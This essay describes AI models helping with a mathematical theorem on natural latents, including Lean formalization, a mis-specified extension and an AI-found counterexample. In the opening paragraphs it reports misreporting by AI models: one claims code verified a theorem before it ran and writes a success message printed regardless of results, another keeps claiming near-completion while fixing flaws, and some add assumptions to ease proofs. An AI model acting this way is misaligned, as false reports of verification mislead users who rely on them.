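AI models are cheap and available at any hour, which makes them useful as reviewers, but they can be too ready to confirm a result. After Lorell posted his proof with the alternative measure of error in October 2025, a reader who had not studied it in depth asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test it. Claude wrote a program with four examples and said that the code verified the theorem, although nobody had run it yet. The program ended by printing that all the examples had confirmed the theorem, and it would have printed this even if some had failed, so that message was not evidence for the theorem. The individual tests were real, and the reader, who had not read the code, reported that they passed. A further search for counterexamples found none.

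Computer-checked proofs are much harder to fake. Lorell's 2026 proof is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote it, human or AI. Lorell spent about a month trying different ways to get leading AI models to produce the proof. He did not write it out in ordinary prose, joking that it was unfit for "even impolite human company".

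AI tools improved quickly. In October 2025, while trying to repair the flawed result, Wentworth and Lorell used a language model to help with a short proof of one piece, and described this as a small point in favor of using such models. Ten months later, AI models helped Lorell prove the whole theorem.

Another participant had tried the same thing with Claude Fable. After about two weeks of prompting, Fable claimed to have a similar result with a large constant. The participant didn't trust the result and told Fable to write the proof in Lean. Over the next week, Fable found and fixed flaws dozens of times, while still reporting that it needed only a couple more sessions. The participant gave up without knowing how much of the proof was real. The attempt failed, but asking for a formal proof kept the participant from posting the first version as a breakthrough, as someone less careful could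 have done.

Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is the one its author meant to prove. One reader raised this worry about Lorell's result, and another had seen AI models add assumptions that made the proof easier. The second reader had good evidence that this had not happened here. Before Lorell's post, they had written a formal statement of the same conjecture without using AI, and Lorell's proof needed only a little extra code to establish that version too. Someone else had asked a team of AI models to inspect the proof, and the models reported no problems. This is weaker evidence because, as another commenter pointed out, a model that reads AI-written text may start to reason the same way as the model that wrote it.

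A mismatch did occur in a later extension of the theorem. Lorell's version covers two measurements, and a reader used mainly GPT-5.6 to produce a Lean proof for any number of them. The reader checked and approved the definitions, then noticed, with some embarrassment, that the proof was about the wrong kind of summary. Lean had correctly accepted the proof, but it covered summaries that someone could work out from all the measurements but one, when the reader had meant those that could be worked out from any single measurement. The reader soon added proofs for both kinds and everything in between.

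AI can also be good for criticism when its objections are easy to check. One reader disliked that Lorell's theorem adds several kinds of error together, and proposed a neater version in which the deterministic summary could leave no more connection between the two measurements than the original summary did. Another reader, who found the subject too hard to follow, posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5.

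The counterexample uses a fair coin and a second coin that usually, but not always, matches it. A summary reveals the first coin 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. Its redundancy error measures how far the two coins disagree about what the summary says, and is very small because the summary is usually blank. A deterministic summary can't be blank at random. If it is always blank, it leaves slightly too much connection between the coins. Any other deterministic summary has at least 100 times the original's redundancy error. Revealing the coin even less often makes this ratio arbitrarily large, so no constant can work. The reader who had proposed the neater version agreed that it was false and began working on a weaker one. Anyone who knew the definitions could check the example without having to trust Claude.

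### Correct theorems that may not matter

Even a correct proof of the intended theorem may be of little use. The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem held up when it was formalized in 2023, but Wentworth told the reviewers that its relevance to abstractions was unclear.

The reviewers also objected that the definition of redundant information can give different results depending on how a system is described. In their example, two particles are always on the same side of a line. An observer who knows where one is learns something about the other, so their positions contain redundant information. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its center of mass and the distance between the particles, and then the redundant information disappears. A theorem about redundant information could be correct under both descriptions and still leave open which one to use. Wentworth answered that the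 universe has a strongly preferred description, because things mostly affect what is near them. One reviewer was tentatively skeptical, since describing particles by their center of mass seemed reasonable. A proof assistant can't settle this disagreement, which is about how the mathematics relates to the world.

Opinions also differ on how much the repaired theorem matters. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on it. In 2026 a participant who had spent a lot of AI time on the problem, but not much of their own, wrote that it was just a fun challenge and not particularly important to the agenda compared with many other things.

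Lorell wanted a smaller constant and a simpler proof that people could understand. Another participant argued that if the true constant is about 2, a proof that gets close to it will probably explain why the theorem holds, while a proof that only gives a constant of 500 probably won't. One reader promised to spend however long it took to understand a proof with a small constant.
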